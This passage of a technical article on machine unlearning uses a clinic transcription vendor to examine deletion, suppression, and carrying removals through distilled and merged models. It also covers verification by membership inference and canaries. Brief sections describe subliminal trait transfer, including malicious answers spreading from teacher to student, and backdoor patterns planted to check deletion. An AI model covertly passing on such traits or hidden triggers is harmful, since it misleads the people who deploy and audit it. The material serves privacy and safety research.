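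The researchers also studied non-random forget sets, using a simple statistical model in which the forgotten and retained records share features. In this setting, the retrained model and the model that ascent leads to can lie on opposite sides of the original model. Every step of ascent then moves the model further from the retrained one, so the developer would do better to leave the original unchanged.

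Researchers compared batches of 100 image classifiers that had undergone unlearning with 100 classifiers retrained without the deleted data. Most unlearning runs either changed almost nothing or broke the model. Some runs meant to remove ten random images looked successful, but only with the right learning rate and stopping point, which a developer can't identify without a retrained model for comparison. For one set of images to be removed, 0.2% of the data, combining gradient ascent with ordinary training did work, using about a quarter of the computation needed for retraining.

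The main experiments used image classifiers, so they don't settle how often language models fail in the same way. The argument about targets still applies to language models, and to NPO. For language models, *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* proposes keeping the first checkpoint at which enough tokens in the forget set meet a set condition. This rule determines when to stop, but it doesn't establish whether the resulting model resembles a retrained one. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt methods that use only the forget set. The more the retrained model would depend on the retained data, the harder it is for these methods to reach.

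### Forgotten content that comes back

Approximate unlearning can leave information in a model that later training on unrelated text brings back. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data that contained none of the forgotten content could make models produce that content again. They saw this after unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO and a third method.

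Earlier work attributed the return of unlearned content to further training on text about related topics. A later study found that similar sentence structure mattered more, even when the new text was about different people. Rewording the forget set (the data to be removed) in many different ways before unlearning made the content less likely to return.

This would be a practical problem for the vendor, which presumably keeps fine-tuning its model on new messages. Patients' voice messages sound much alike, so routine updates could accidentally undo the removal. Retraining the model without the 40 messages avoids this risk, because the retrained model has nothing from them to recover.

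### When the request doesn't match what the model memorised

The patient can't tell which parts of the messages the model retained, so a deletion request may not match them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested such mismatches in *Confess What You Know*. For each of 20 invented authors from TOFU, they sorted facts into three groups of five: facts the model had memorised and the request covered, facts the model had memorised but the request left out, and facts the request covered but the model had never learned.

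They then applied gradient ascent for 60 steps. At the start, the model assigned an average probability of over 99% to the correct answers about the memorised facts and about other authors it was supposed to remember.

| Facts | After a request that left some facts out | After also including facts the model never learned |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised and requested | 31% | 29% |
| Memorised but left out | 62% | 38% |
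| About other authors | 66% | 41% |

Facts the request left out faded only about as much as facts about unrelated authors, so forgetting part of what the model knew about a person did not spread to the rest. Adding facts to the request that the model had never learned barely improved the removal and did much more damage to the rest of the model, because the adjustments had nothing to remove and changed everything else instead.

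The researchers' remedy is to question the model about the person, ask follow-up questions, and build the forget set from the claims it repeats consistently. This helps when nobody has the training data. But it misses anything that questioning doesn't bring out, and Cooper and colleagues' work on memorisation suggests that this may be a lot. It also can't show which record a fact came from. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that a person may ask a developer to remove a fact that came from records nobody can identify.

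The vendor is in a better position because it has all 40 transcripts, but it still doesn't know which of them the model retained anything from. Lowering the probability of a message that the model barely retained could harm the model for little benefit. Exact methods avoid this problem because they remove a record's influence whether or not the model memorised it.

### How one deletion can expose someone else

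Exact unlearning can harm the privacy of people who did not request deletion. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) found that models mostly leak unusual records, and that removing the most exposed records made others that had been safe vulnerable to the same attack. For example, if a patient with a rare disease has the most unusual record in the vendor's data, deleting it makes someone else's record the most unusual, and that record may then become vulnerable.

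*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a median to show how perfect retraining can expose the data of people who remain in the dataset. Suppose a clinic publishes the median age of five patients aged 31, 44, 52, 67 and 80, which is 52. The clinic then deletes the 80-year-old's data and recomputes the median from the remaining four ages, as perfect retraining requires, taking the lower of the two middle values. The new median is 44, which is another patient's exact age.

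A median reveals somebody's exact age even before the deletion, but the researchers also prove that deletions can expose data in tasks that a system can perform once with strong privacy protection. For some of these tasks, perfect retraining after each deletion lets an attacker reconstruct nearly the whole dataset. The attacker needs to control only a small number of records, request their deletion one after another and compare the results.

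That task is artificial, and nobody has shown such a complete reconstruction from a language model. Still, the result means that "as if the person had never been there" isn't automatically the safest standard. Cohen and colleagues propose that someone who sees the first model and then requests deletions should learn no more about the remaining people than the first model and the deleted records already reveal. Publishing fewer versions would presumably allow fewer comparisons, which gives the vendor another reason to handle requests in batches.

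### How output filters work

The user's prompt may first pass through an input filter, which can reject it. The output filter then checks the model's answer before the user sees it. This filter may search for fixed strings, such as a phone number, or use a second model trained to recognise personal details. If it finds something, it can mask the words, block the answer or have the model write another.

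Filters can block too little or too much. If the vendor blocks the patient's full name, the model could still describe her as "the woman on Mill Lane whose daughter is called Ines", or give her name in an unexpected spelling. Blocking every mention of the street would spoil other residents' transcripts.

A filter also has to recognise what it blocks. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter for Spider-Man probably has to learn what Spider-Man looks like, so the information stays in the system even if the developer removes it from the model. To block the patient's details specifically, the vendor would have to keep some of them, perhaps in hashed form.

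A filter doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who can run the model without it, including the vendor's staff, gets the same answers as before the deletion request.

### Deletion or suppression

Yoon, Jun and No argue that most of what researchers call unlearning in language models is closer to filtering than to deletion. They would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim to match a model retrained without a specified forget set. Gradient ascent and NPO, as usually applied, make certain outputs less likely. Other methods train the model to say "I don't know", replace one fact with another, or scramble its internal processing of certain prompts. All of these are forms of suppression because they change what the model does when someone asks.

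The difference between removing the data's influence and suppressing it matters because suppression does well on the usual tests. If a lower score on questions about the forget set counts as better, a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score. A model retrained without the forget set would score worse, because it would answer some questions correctly by guessing or from other records.

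Training data can also improve a model's skills. In one of their examples, a developer trains a model on mathematical solutions that it had no right to use. The model could later refuse to discuss those problems and still be better at mathematics because it trained on the solutions. Unlearning in the strict sense would remove that improvement too, unless a model trained without the solutions would have had it anyway. In the clinic case, the patient's messages may have helped the model recognise the name of a rare drug, and suppression could hide the patient's information without removing that improvement.

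The opposing view is that people mainly want models not to reveal things. Yoon, Jun and No accept that suppressing information is often enough when the only aim is to control outputs. Suppression can even do more than deletion then, since it can also block a fact that the model guessed or learned from somebody else's record. If the vendor offered its model only through its own website, and the patient's only worry was that a stranger might see the diagnosis, a good filter could protect the patient better than retraining on data that still included the pharmacist's message.

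The case for suppression is weaker if the patient objects to the vendor profiting from the messages at all, or if the vendor had no right to train on them, because the vendor keeps whatever the model gained from them. It is also weaker once other people hold the weights, since they can leave out the filter and may accidentally undo the adjustments. Retraining a fine-tuned model like the vendor's is affordable, so cost is a poor excuse for offering suppression alone. The developer of a very large model has a better excuse, but it should tell the person that it has made their data harder to extract, not that it has deleted the data from the model.

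## Carrying the removal into fine-tuned and distilled models

If the vendor fine-tunes the open-weight model again without the 40 messages and starts selling access to the new version, the second firm's student model and the hobbyist's merged model stay the same. Someone has to correct each of them separately, and the quality of each correction is limited by the models and data used to make it.

### Which models need recomputing

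Deeraj S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026), in *IDSISA*, call a model causally exact with respect to deleted records if the computation that produced its weights never used those records or anything derived from the weights of a model that fails this test. The second firm never processed the patient's messages, but its student model fails this strict test because it was trained on answers from a model that had been trained on them.

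Exact unlearning compares the models that two procedures are likely to produce. Causal exactness depends only on what went into a model, so a model can meet one standard and not the other. For example, a model that learned from an unusual mix of clean teachers is causally exact even if ordinary retraining would never have produced it. A student trained only on the vendor's answers about opening hours is not causally exact, although it probably contains no information about the patient.

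The researchers needed the rule because they had changed SISA, the sharding method. In IDSISA, when a deletion requires retraining one shard's model, that model is also trained on the outputs of models whose shards the request didn't touch. This recovers some of the accuracy lost to sharding, but it makes the models depend on one another. Suppose shard 1's model is used to retrain shard 2's in March, and someone whose data is in shard 1 requests deletion in April. Retraining only the first model would leave the second with whatever it had learned from the deleted data through the first.

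The remedy is to keep a graph of which model taught which and follow its arrows forwards. If A₀ is the set of models trained directly on the deleted records, the set to recompute is

C(A₀) = A₀ ∪ {every model reachable from A₀ along the arrows}

The system rolls each model in this set back to a checkpoint from before it first used anything affected, then retrains it using only models outside the set as teachers. The researchers prove that every model is then causally exact after any sequence of requests, no matter how long the chains between models are.

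The amount of retraining depends on the pattern of requests. The team ran ten deletion requests on a system of ten image classifiers, alternating between whole categories of pictures and random selections. None spread beyond the shards that held the deleted pictures, because each random selection included pictures from nearly all ten shards, which cleared the links between them. The team then made eight requests in a row for whole categories. Five spread to other shards, and two of those required retraining all ten models. Over the eight requests, the system retrained models 61 times, compared with 48 if nothing had spread.

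An extra 27% seems tolerable, but the figure comes from a small system, and the team didn't test transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. To save time, the team also started every model in this test from one trained on the full dataset, including the pictures it later deleted. None of those models was clean by the paper's definition, although this doesn't affect the count of retrainings.

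The proof also covers only weights, not the answers a system gave before the deletion. In the clinic's chain, the data passed to later models through those answers. The second firm saved several hundred thousand of them, and under this rule it would have to discard them all, because they came from weights trained on the patient's messages. The student and the merged model would also have to be discarded. The open-weight model could stay, since nothing from the vendor went back into it.

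The models in the clinic's chain also have to be repaired in order. The second firm wants answers from the vendor's model in particular, so it has to wait for the vendor to finish, and the hobbyist then has to wait for the second firm. IDSISA can repair models in any order because it always takes its teachers from outside the affected group.

### Correcting a fine-tuned model

Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned a copy of the vendor's old weights on its own discharge letters. The dependable remedy is to repeat the fine-tuning on the vendor's new weights. If the new weights are causally exact, and the old model was not used to write the letters, the hospital's new model will be causally exact too. But the hospital needs the letters to repeat the fine-tuning, and it may have deleted them after training, as data minimisation encourages.

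A tempting shortcut is to add the change in the base model's weights to the hospital's model:

θ(new child) = θ(old child) + θ(new base) − θ(old base)

The shortcut needs no training data and hardly any computing. If the hospital trained a LoRA add-on, the shortcut means attaching the old add-on to the new base. The result is right only if fine-tuning would have changed the new base exactly as it changed the old one.

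The shortcut can give a weight the wrong value. Suppose a weight is 1.0 in the old base and 0.8 in the new one, and the hospital's fine-tuning moves it halfway to 2.0. The hospital's current model has 1.5, and repeating the fine-tuning on the new base would give 1.4. The shortcut subtracts the full 0.2 difference between the bases and gives 1.3, which overcorrects. If fine-tuning had moved the weight all the way to 2.0, repeating it on the new base would also give 2.0, but the shortcut would give 1.8. The shortcut would be exactly right if fine-tuning had left the weight unchanged.

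In a real model, billions of weights interact, so nobody can work out the error on paper. The hospital could measure it by repeating the fine-tuning and comparing the two models, but it would then already have the retrained model and wouldn't need the shortcut. Even if the error were tiny, the result wouldn't be causally exact, because the hospital's adjustments came from training that started at the old weights.

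For a simple merge, the same arithmetic is exact apart from rounding, since merging involves no training. If the hobbyist averaged the student with one other model, swapping in a corrected student changes each merged weight by half the difference between the old student and the new. If the hobbyist still has the other model, averaging it with the corrected student is just as easy. Either way, the hobbyist would have to be sure that the other model doesn't also descend from the vendor's model.

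#### Editing parents and children at the same time

*Fishers Harvest Parallel Unlearning in Inherited Model Networks* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents FIUn, a method that avoids both retraining and waiting. FIUn searches a graph of models for the first ones trained on the unwanted data. For each weight in such a model's last layer, it calculates the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions on the unwanted data are to that weight. It makes the same calculation for each descendant, but on the descendant's own training data.

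FIUn compares a weight's sensitivity to the unwanted data, F̂, with its sensitivity to the descendant's own data, F. If F̂/F exceeds a threshold, FIUn multiplies the weight by a factor that shrinks as F̂/F grows; otherwise it leaves the weight unchanged. If a descendant has several affected ancestors, FIUn uses the largest F̂ among them. Every F̂ comes from the top of the graph, so a child model can be updated before its parent.

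The researchers tested FIUn on image classifiers that had to forget whole categories. After they removed one category, average accuracy was 0% on that category and 94.53% on the others. When they removed several, the averages were 1.07% on the removed categories and 84.77% on the rest. FIUn took 99% less time than other methods.

Accuracy losses further down the graph can be much larger than these averages. In one test, the team removed ten of 200 categories from a large classifier and two of its descendants. Retraining kept accuracy on the remaining categories at 99.99% in all three models. FIUn left it at 86% in the first model, 55% in the second and 45% in the third. A smaller classifier stayed above 97% throughout.

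FIUn changes only the last layer, so anything that earlier layers learned from the data remains. It is also better suited to removing an image category, such as leopards, than one patient's messages, which aren't a category and mostly contain words that also appear in other people's messages. One advantage for a chain of companies is that the vendor could publish its sensitivity figures without sending anyone the transcripts. The hospital could use these figures because its weights correspond to the vendor's, but the second firm's smaller student has different weights, so they wouldn't apply to it.

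### What a student keeps from its teacher

Correcting a teacher model doesn't correct its students, because they have already learned from its old answers. It is harder to establish how much of one person's data they learned. Borkar and colleagues found that students picked up only a few of the passages that their teacher alone had memorised, but a model can retain traces of a passage it can't recite.

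Membership inference tests look for such traces. In *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation*, Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025) ran three of these tests on 12 pairs of teachers and students. Overall accuracy was similar, but the tests recognised training data more often in the students than in the teachers. That doesn't prove that the traces came through the teacher, because the researchers count all of a teacher's training data as the student's too, and students often train on some of the same text directly. They also cite an earlier comparison on hospital data, by Jagannatha and co-authors, in which BERT, an early language model, leaked more than its distilled version.

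*Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of distillation in which the teacher receives information that the student never gets. The student answers a question, and the teacher, which also has a reference answer, supplies target probabilities for each next token in the student's answer. In the paper's example, the teacher has access to confidential clinical annotations, while the student gets only the case description.

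The researchers tested 15 student models in mathematics, medicine and programming. Their test for identifying which records had been used in the distillation scored 0.875 on average, where 0.5 is chance. The best existing test for each student averaged 0.614. Existing tests did badly because they measure the probability the student assigns to the reference answer, which this kind of training doesn't directly raise. The new test generates fresh answers from the student and compares its token probabilities with those of eight models trained without the record. In one experiment, only about 7% of tokens were more probable under the student than under all eight.

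An attacker would need to know the full record, the base model, the teacher and the training settings. The student also trained on the questions, so part of the signal may come from the questions rather than the hidden answers. More importantly for the clinic's chain, the experiment tested records that the teacher received during distillation. The vendor's model learned from the patient's messages earlier, and the experiment doesn't show whether anyone could detect those messages in the second firm's student.

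#### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A student model can also pick up traits from text that never mentions them. In experiments by Cloud and colleagues, a teacher model that preferred owls generated lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. The effect depended on the teacher and student having the same base model or very similar ones.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment successfully and then tried actors, politicians and chess moves. In a Qwen model, training on numbers from a teacher primed to like Donald Trump raised the share of answers that named him from about 0.06% to 78%. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. It sometimes even reversed. Qwen students became less likely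 to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers primed to like them.

Filtering the numbers wouldn't have helped much. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell one teacher's lists from an ordinary model's, and it scored 0.53, barely above chance.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*. A list from an owl-loving teacher is, on average, slightly more probable under a model told to love owls than under a neutral one. A student built on the same base model shares this slight bias, so training on the list nudges it towards owls. One list has almost no effect. When the researchers scored lists by the size of this bias, the scores correlated weakly with the change in the student after one training step (0.05 to 0.27) but strongly with the change after 200 steps (0.77 to 0.85).

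Transfer between different base models was much weaker, presumably because they don't share the bias. The team also tested a training penalty that limits drift in the direction of the unwanted trait. With the penalty, the rate of malicious answers that a student picked up from its teacher fell from 29.55% to 6.45%.

If the second firm built its student on the same open-weight model as the vendor, it would meet the same-base condition. Removing every answer that mentions the patient might then not remove all of the patient's influence on the student. But these traits pushed the student in the same direction across thousands of examples, whereas 40 messages among a great many would hardly change the vendor's model.

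### Limiting how far a teacher's data can spread

A developer that expects deletion requests can arrange distillation so that less needs recomputing. Splitting both the teacher and the student into shards isn't enough if every student shard learns from the teacher's combined answer. Each student shard then depends on all the teacher's data, so deleting any of that data means retraining the whole student.

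Quan, Li and Montana (2025), in *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning for Distillation*, solve this by dividing the teacher's parts among the student's parts. In their system, PURGE, each part of the student learns only from its own group of teachers, which are added one at a time. The student part trains on its first batch of data with answers from one teacher, on the second with the average of two teachers' answers, and so on. If data must be removed from the third teacher, the system corrects that teacher, restores the student part to its state before the third batch, and resumes training with new answers from that batch on, leaving the student's other parts unchanged.

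For M teacher parts, N student parts, c = M/N teachers in each group and r slices of data per batch, the predicted speed-up over retraining the whole student is

N × (6c²r + 6c) / (4c²r + 3cr + 3c − r + 3)

With one teacher per student part, the fraction equals 1 and the speed-up is N. The researchers measured a speed-up of about 32 times with 32 teachers and 32 student parts on a handwritten-digit task, not counting the time to correct the teacher and produce new answers. A single student part that learned from all 32 teachers would retrain only about 1.5 times faster. Accuracy was about the same for PURGE (97.16%) and ordinary sharded distillation (97.08%). On a harder task with 100 categories, both fell to 26–27%, but the teacher itself reached only 30.5%.

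As with SISA, the saving shrinks when one person's records are scattered. If the patient's 40 transcripts were placed at random among 32 teacher parts, they would affect about 23 of those parts, and the 32-fold saving would fall to about 1.4-fold. Keeping each patient's transcripts together would help here too, but before anyone asked for a deletion, the vendor would already have to be running its model as separate parts and selling the second firm answers from each part separately.

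### When models teach each other

In the clinic's chain, influence flows from the vendor to the second firm to the hobbyist, but in some systems it also flows back. *Tracing Knowledge Lineage for Federated Unlearning under Mutual Distillation* (Ding, Huang and Wang, 2026) studies a server that runs a large model and many devices that run small ones. Each device trains its model on private data. The server sends the devices its model's answers to a set of public prompts, and the devices train their models on those answers. The devices then send back their own models' answers, and the server trains its model on them.

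If the operator corrects only the server's model, the devices' next answers can teach it the deleted material again. The researchers call this resurrection. They let r_j[t] stand for the residual influence in model j at round t, as a share of the data's original effect. One round of training changes the list of these shares according to

r[t+1] = W r[t]

The entry of W in row i and column j is the share of model j's residual influence that model i inherits in that round. Each diagonal entry is the share of its own residual influence that a model keeps.

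Over many rounds, the residual influence grows or shrinks by a roughly constant factor per round, the spectral radius of W (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues). If this factor is below 1, the influence fades and its sum over all future rounds is finite. If it is 1 or more and the models are all connected, any remaining influence makes that sum infinite.

#### A calculation with two models

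Take one teacher and one student, with

W = 0.8 × [[1, g], [g, 1]]

Each model keeps 80% of its residual influence from one round to the next and passes a share 0.8g to the other. Suppose the operator corrects the teacher completely and leaves the student alone, so the two start at 0 and 1. Each round multiplies their sum by 0.8(1 + g). Adding up all the rounds, including the starting one, gives the total exposure:

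1 + 0.8(1 + g) + [0.8(1 + g)]² + … = 1/(0.2 − 0.8g)

This holds as long as g is below 0.25.

| Strength of mutual teaching, g | Factor per round | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 8.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 25 |
| 0.24 | 0.992 | 125 |
| 0.3 | 1.04 | Grows without limit |

At g = 0.2, the corrected teacher has regained 16% of the data's original effect after one round and 36% after six, and then the effect slowly fades. At g = 0.3, the total never stops growing in this linear model. A real model can't hold more than 100% of the effect, so in practice crossing the threshold would mean the influence persists instead of fading. If the teacher learned nothing from the student, the exposure would be 5 however much the student learned from the teacher.

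Distillation can push a system over the threshold because the teacher keeps all the influence it passes on, so each student adds another copy. Averaging alone can't do this because it only mixes the influence that is already there.

#### Choosing which models to correct

HERD, the method that Ding, Huang and Wang built on this analysis, doesn't recompute every affected model. The server logs each exchange. At the start of training it also plants a few harmless invented facts and measures how far they spread, which shows how much influence each kind of exchange carries. It can then calculate the future exposure that one unit of residual influence in each model would cause:

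φ = (I − Wᵀ)⁻¹ 1

Here I is the identity matrix, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and 1 is a column of ones. The server corrects the set of models that takes the fewest resources to correct while keeping the expected exposure from all the others below a chosen limit. It also blocks later exchanges whose content matches the deleted data. If a device was offline when the request arrived and is still influenced too much by the deleted data, the server corrects it before accepting its answers.

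The researchers simulated 50 devices and a server. The server ran a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Half the devices ran a smaller Qwen model, and the other half ran a small Llama model. Each device held facts about four invented authors from the TOFU dataset. Halfway through 20 rounds, a request arrived to remove one device's data.

| Method | Total exposure | Cost of correction (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
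| Correct the teacher only | 171.9 | 20 |
| PURGE | 43.8 | 449 |
| FIUn | 26.6 | 228 |
| UNDO | 16.4 | 1,372 |
| HERD | 13.5 | 83 |
| Retrain everything | 0 | 4,035 |

The influence could remain in 52 places: the server's model, the 50 students and a store of old answers. HERD corrected about 16 of them, and FIUn and UNDO corrected about 35. With roughly ten rounds left, the highest possible exposure was around 520. Correcting only the teacher left about a third of that exposure, and HERD left less than 3%.

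Most of the 171.9 seems to have come from uncorrected students, and relatively little from resurrection. The corrected teacher's score on the forgotten authors rose again by only 4.7 percentage points on average. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that students keep what they learned than that they pass it back to the teacher.

HERD relies on the uncorrected models forgetting as they continue training, but a published file of weights doesn't train any further. For the hobbyist's merged model, the 0.8 in the calculation would be 1, and the exposure would keep accumulating for as long as people used the model. Even models that continue training may forget slowly, as Li and colleagues' medical model did.

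To block later exchanges, the server also has to keep the deleted data, or something derived from it, so that it can recognise that data. Any filter aimed at one person's details has this drawback.

#### Distilling the students again

UNDO, a method from *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee et al., 2025), came closest to HERD in this test. As Ding and colleagues describe it, the operator adds noise to each affected model's weights and then distils the model again from the corrected teacher. The noise disrupts what the old weights retained, and training on the teacher's answers restores the useful skills.

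UNDO left no measurable resurrection after the removal of one device's data, so it protected the teacher slightly better than HERD did. But it resends all the distillation answers to every affected model, which took more than 16 times as long as HERD's corrections. UNDO still took a third as long as retraining everything, because the models didn't start from scratch.

The second firm could do something similar by submitting its prompts to the vendor's new model and training its student on the new answers. If it started from the noisy old student, the result would not be causally exact, since those weights still derive from the patient's messages. If it started from a base model that never had those messages, and the vendor's new model was causally exact, the new student would be too. The firm would pay for a few hundred thousand answers either way, so starting from the old student would save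 only on training.

### When a model helps to write its own training data

In the cases so far, the retained data was clean and only the models needed correcting, but the retained data may also be affected if a model helps produce the data for its next version. Ding, Huang and Dong (2026), in *When Unlearning Fails*, study robots that collect examples of their own successful movements and train on them. If the deleted data influenced how a robot moved, it also influenced the examples the robot recorded. Retraining on everything except the deleted data can then bring the behaviour back.

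The researchers simulated five robots learning ten tasks. After five rounds, a deletion request arrived covering particular movements, all of one robot's data, or all data about one task. Over the next eight rounds, they measured how often the forgotten behaviour reappeared, relative to its rate before the deletion. Their method, MUTE, adjusts the model and also sets aside examples that an affected version of the model helped to collect. These results are for the smaller of two models.

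| Data removed | Retrained on the remaining data | MUTE | A system that never had the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular movements | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| One robot's data | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| One task | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Retraining, the standard remedy for a single model, failed badly here. The last column is the fair comparison, because a model can relearn some behaviour from other examples. For particular movements, MUTE fell well below that level, so it suppressed behaviour that a clean system would have learned anyway. With the larger model, its results were close to the clean system's for all three kinds of request.

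MUTE uses a log of which model version collected which examples to estimate how strongly the deleted data influenced each example. These estimates were nearly useless for picking out the affected examples, scoring 0.51 where 0.5 is chance. The method worked because it set aside almost everything collected after the deleted data first entered training, much as the rule for causal exactness would require. Setting aside so much data also made the robots worse at their remaining tasks. In the worst case, they succeeded at 41% of them, compared with 56% after ordinary retraining.

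The vendor could have the same problem if it trains on transcripts that its own model drafted. Suppose the model learned an unusual drug name from the patient's messages and wrote it into other patients' transcripts. Those transcripts would stay in the training data after the vendor removed the 40 messages. A new model trained on them wouldn't be causally exact, even if the vendor started again from the open-weight model. Forty messages probably influenced the other transcripts far less than the deleted data influenced the robots' movements, and corrections by clinic staff would remove some of the effect. The vendor could avoid the problem by keeping the recordings and transcribing them again with a model that wasn't trained on the messages, but this conflicts with deleting recordings once they are no longer needed.

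### What changes when different companies own the models

IDSISA, PURGE, HERD and MUTE all assume a single operator that sets up the training, records every exchange and can have any model corrected. FIUn allows for separate owners but assumes they all follow the agreed procedure. These assumptions fit a large developer that distils small models from its own large one. Such a developer could keep a complete lineage graph and recompute the affected models in the right order.

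In the clinic's chain, the vendor can't restore a checkpoint of the second firm's student model, and it doesn't know which of its answers the firm kept. The firm has the prompts and the student's base model but can't produce corrected answers without the vendor. The hobbyist needs a corrected student from the firm. CNIL's tracing tool, Genmod, wouldn't show the link between the vendor and the firm.

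The vendor also could not safely tell the others what to look for. Checking the student for traces of the patient means prompting it about the contents of the messages, which the second firm has never had. HERD avoids this by keeping the deleted data on the server and estimating each model's residual influence from the log of exchanges, but separate companies have no such server. If the vendor sent the 40 transcripts to everyone who might need to test a model, it would give the patient's data to companies that had never held it.

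The vendor can announce which version of its model it has withdrawn and offer a corrected one, instead of sending the transcripts. The second firm could then discard everything it had generated with the old version and distil its student model again, without learning who had asked for the deletion or what the messages contained. The firm would need to have recorded which version produced each saved answer, and to have a reason to pay for the work.

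## Checking that a deletion has been carried out

Suppose the vendor tells the clinic that it has deleted the 40 transcripts and replaced its model. The clinic, the patient or an auditor working for them must then decide whether to believe the vendor.

The notice is the easiest part to check, because the vendor can produce its emails and any replies. Stored copies are harder, because an auditor can search the vendor's training files and backups for the 40 random numbers but would miss a copy on a laptop that nobody mentioned. A record's influence on the model is the hardest to check, because nobody can look up a record in the weights.

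*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu et al., 2025) surveys the methods for checking whether data has been deleted from a model. Which methods a checker can use depends mostly on what the provider lets them see.

| What the checker can see | Possible checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Membership inference tests, planted records | The provider controls the outputs |
| Weights | Comparison with a retrained model, certified bounds, audits of internal computation | Each needs something extra, such as a second model or a special training method |
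| Training records | Replay, cryptographic or hardware-backed proofs | High cost, and the provider must prepare before training |

### Membership inference tests

Models usually assign somewhat higher probabilities to records from their training data than to similar new records. In the simplest membership inference test, the checker measures the probability that the model assigns to one of the patient's messages and classifies the message as training data if that probability exceeds a threshold.

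A model gives a common sentence a high probability whether or not it was trained on it, so a better test also estimates the score the message would have received without that training. CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for organisations to try out its auditing software, explains the usual method. The tester trains several substitute models, known as shadow models, some with a given record and some without it. The tester then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their responses, and applies it to the real model.

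Shadow models take a long time to prepare. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, needed almost six hours to prepare 16 of them for a small image classifier, after which an audit took under two seconds. The vendor would need 16 more fine-tuning runs to make that many shadow models, but could replace the model with a single run that leaves out the messages.

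The checker also needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't return, and the messages, which the vendor has supposedly deleted. The clinic could supply transcripts from the patient's medical file if it kept them. Otherwise the vendor would have to keep its own copies until someone had tested the retrained model.

#### Why a negative result is weak evidence

Suppose a test flags 10% of the messages that a model was trained on and 1% of those it wasn't. Before testing, the checker thinks it equally likely that the vendor removed a message or left it in. In 2,000 such cases, the results would on average be:

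| Test result | Still in the training data | Removed | Chance that the message is still in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 100 | 10 | 100/110, about 91% |
| Negative | 900 | 990 | 900/1,890, about 48% |

A positive result is therefore strong evidence that the vendor left the message in, but a negative result is very weak evidence that the vendor removed it, because the test misses 90% of the messages that are still there.

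The conclusion also depends on how likely the checker thought failure was before the test. If the checker trusts the vendor and puts the chance of failure at 10%, a positive result raises it only to 53%, and a negative one lowers it to 9%.

Testing all 40 messages could give much stronger evidence. If the vendor had left them all in and the results were independent, the chance of 40 negatives would be 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. If it had removed them all, the chance would be 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%. Forty negatives would therefore cut the probability that the messages are still there from 50% to about 2%. But a vendor that had removed them all would still have a 33% chance of at least one false positive, so the checker should decide beforehand how many positives count as a failure.

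Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because a test that catches 10% of records on average may catch most of the unusual ones and hardly any of the ordinary ones. Xue and colleagues report that many output-based tests work best on atypical records and underestimate how often ordinary ones remain. If the patient's messages are all ordinary, 40 negative results may provide little more evidence of deletion than one.

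A positive result can also mislead. If the pharmacist's message repeats the patient's words, a properly retrained model may still assign those words an unusually high probability.

### Planted canary records

A canary is an invented record that someone plants in training data to look for later. The clinic could add one made-up message to each patient's recordings, ending in a random six-digit reference number. When a patient requests deletion, the vendor has to remove the canary along with the real messages. The clinic then checks whether the model still gives that number a higher probability than other six-digit numbers.

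Unlike a real message, a canary has a known false alarm rate. Its number is picked at random from 1,000,000 possibilities, so a model that never trained on the canary should rank that number among the 1,000 most probable only about one time in 1,000.

Other methods plant a hidden pattern instead of a whole record. With a backdoor, the pattern trains the model to give a particular response. If the model still gives that response after the deletion, some of the data's influence remains. Xue and colleagues also describe WaterDrum, by Lu and co-authors, which watermarks the training text of a language model. The watermark's trace should disappear from the model's output once the provider has removed the data. Most of these methods need only the model's outputs.

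These methods all need someone to act before training, so it is too late to use them for the patient. Most also measure the combined effect of a group of records and can't show what happened to a single message. Changes to the model or its security measures can erase the signal by accident. A vendor that recognises the canaries could delete them and keep the real messages. In a medical product, the model could also learn something false from an invented message.

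### Comparing the model with a retrained one

The most direct check is to retrain a model without the messages, then run the same tests on it and on the model being checked. The checker needs several retrained models to know how much their results normally vary. Comparing weights works only if the runs share the same starting point, data order and random numbers.

Test scores are hard to interpret without a retrained model for comparison. *TrustErase* (Hendrix, Russo and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for removing one category of pictures from an image classifier. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a retrained model scored 0.140 on the paper's membership test, where lower is better. Gradient ascent scored 0, but the model's accuracy on the remaining categories had fallen to 21%.

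Tests can also give conflicting results. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, one method reduced accuracy on the forgotten category to 0%, just as retraining did. Yet its membership score was 0.994, worse than the original model's 0.816. A company could therefore report complete success by publishing only the accuracy figure.

Developers of large language models rarely have a retrained model to calibrate the tests against. Xue and colleagues suggest retraining small parts of the model, or retraining on small subsets of the data, and checking whether several independent tests agree. The vendor could repeat its fine-tuning, but it should then put the new model into service rather than use it only to calibrate the tests.

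### Certified bounds

If an approximate unlearning method has a proven bound, set by ε and δ, that bound limits how well any test can distinguish the adjusted model from a retrained one. When δ is negligible, no test can flag the adjusted model more than e^ε times as often as it flags a retrained one.

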